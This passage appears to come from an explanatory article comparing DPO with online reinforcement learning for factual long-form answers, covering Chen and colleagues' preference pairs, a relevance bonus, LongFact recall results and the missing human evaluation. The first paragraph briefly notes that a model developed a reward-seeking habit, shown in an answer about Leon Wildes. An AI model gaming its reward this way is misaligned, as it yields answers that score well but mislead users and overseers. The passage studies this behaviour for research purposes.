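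DPO learns from answers written before training, but the answer about Leon Wildes shows a habit that the model developed while learning to earn more reward. In online training, the judge can penalize such answers as soon as they appear. If they are rare in the original samples, few DPO pairs will teach the model to avoid them.

DPO also uses only the ranking of two answers, not the size of the difference between their scores. All of Chen's DPO pairs differ by more than 0.1 in precision, so adding a relevance bonus of 0.1 to the scores could not have reversed the ranking in any pair and could only have changed which pairs the team selected. To have more effect, relevance would need a larger weight or, as in FLAME, its own set of pairs.

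*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* also gives reason for caution. On LongFact, ranking DPO pairs by coverage and accuracy raised recall by 2.9 points. Reinforcement learning with the same factual scores raised it by 26.5 points, although that run also rewarded general answer quality and penalized excessive length.

We also don't know whether people would agree with the judge about relevance. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation because checking facts in long answers is expensive. Asking people which of two answers they find more useful would cost much less, since they would not have to verify every claim.
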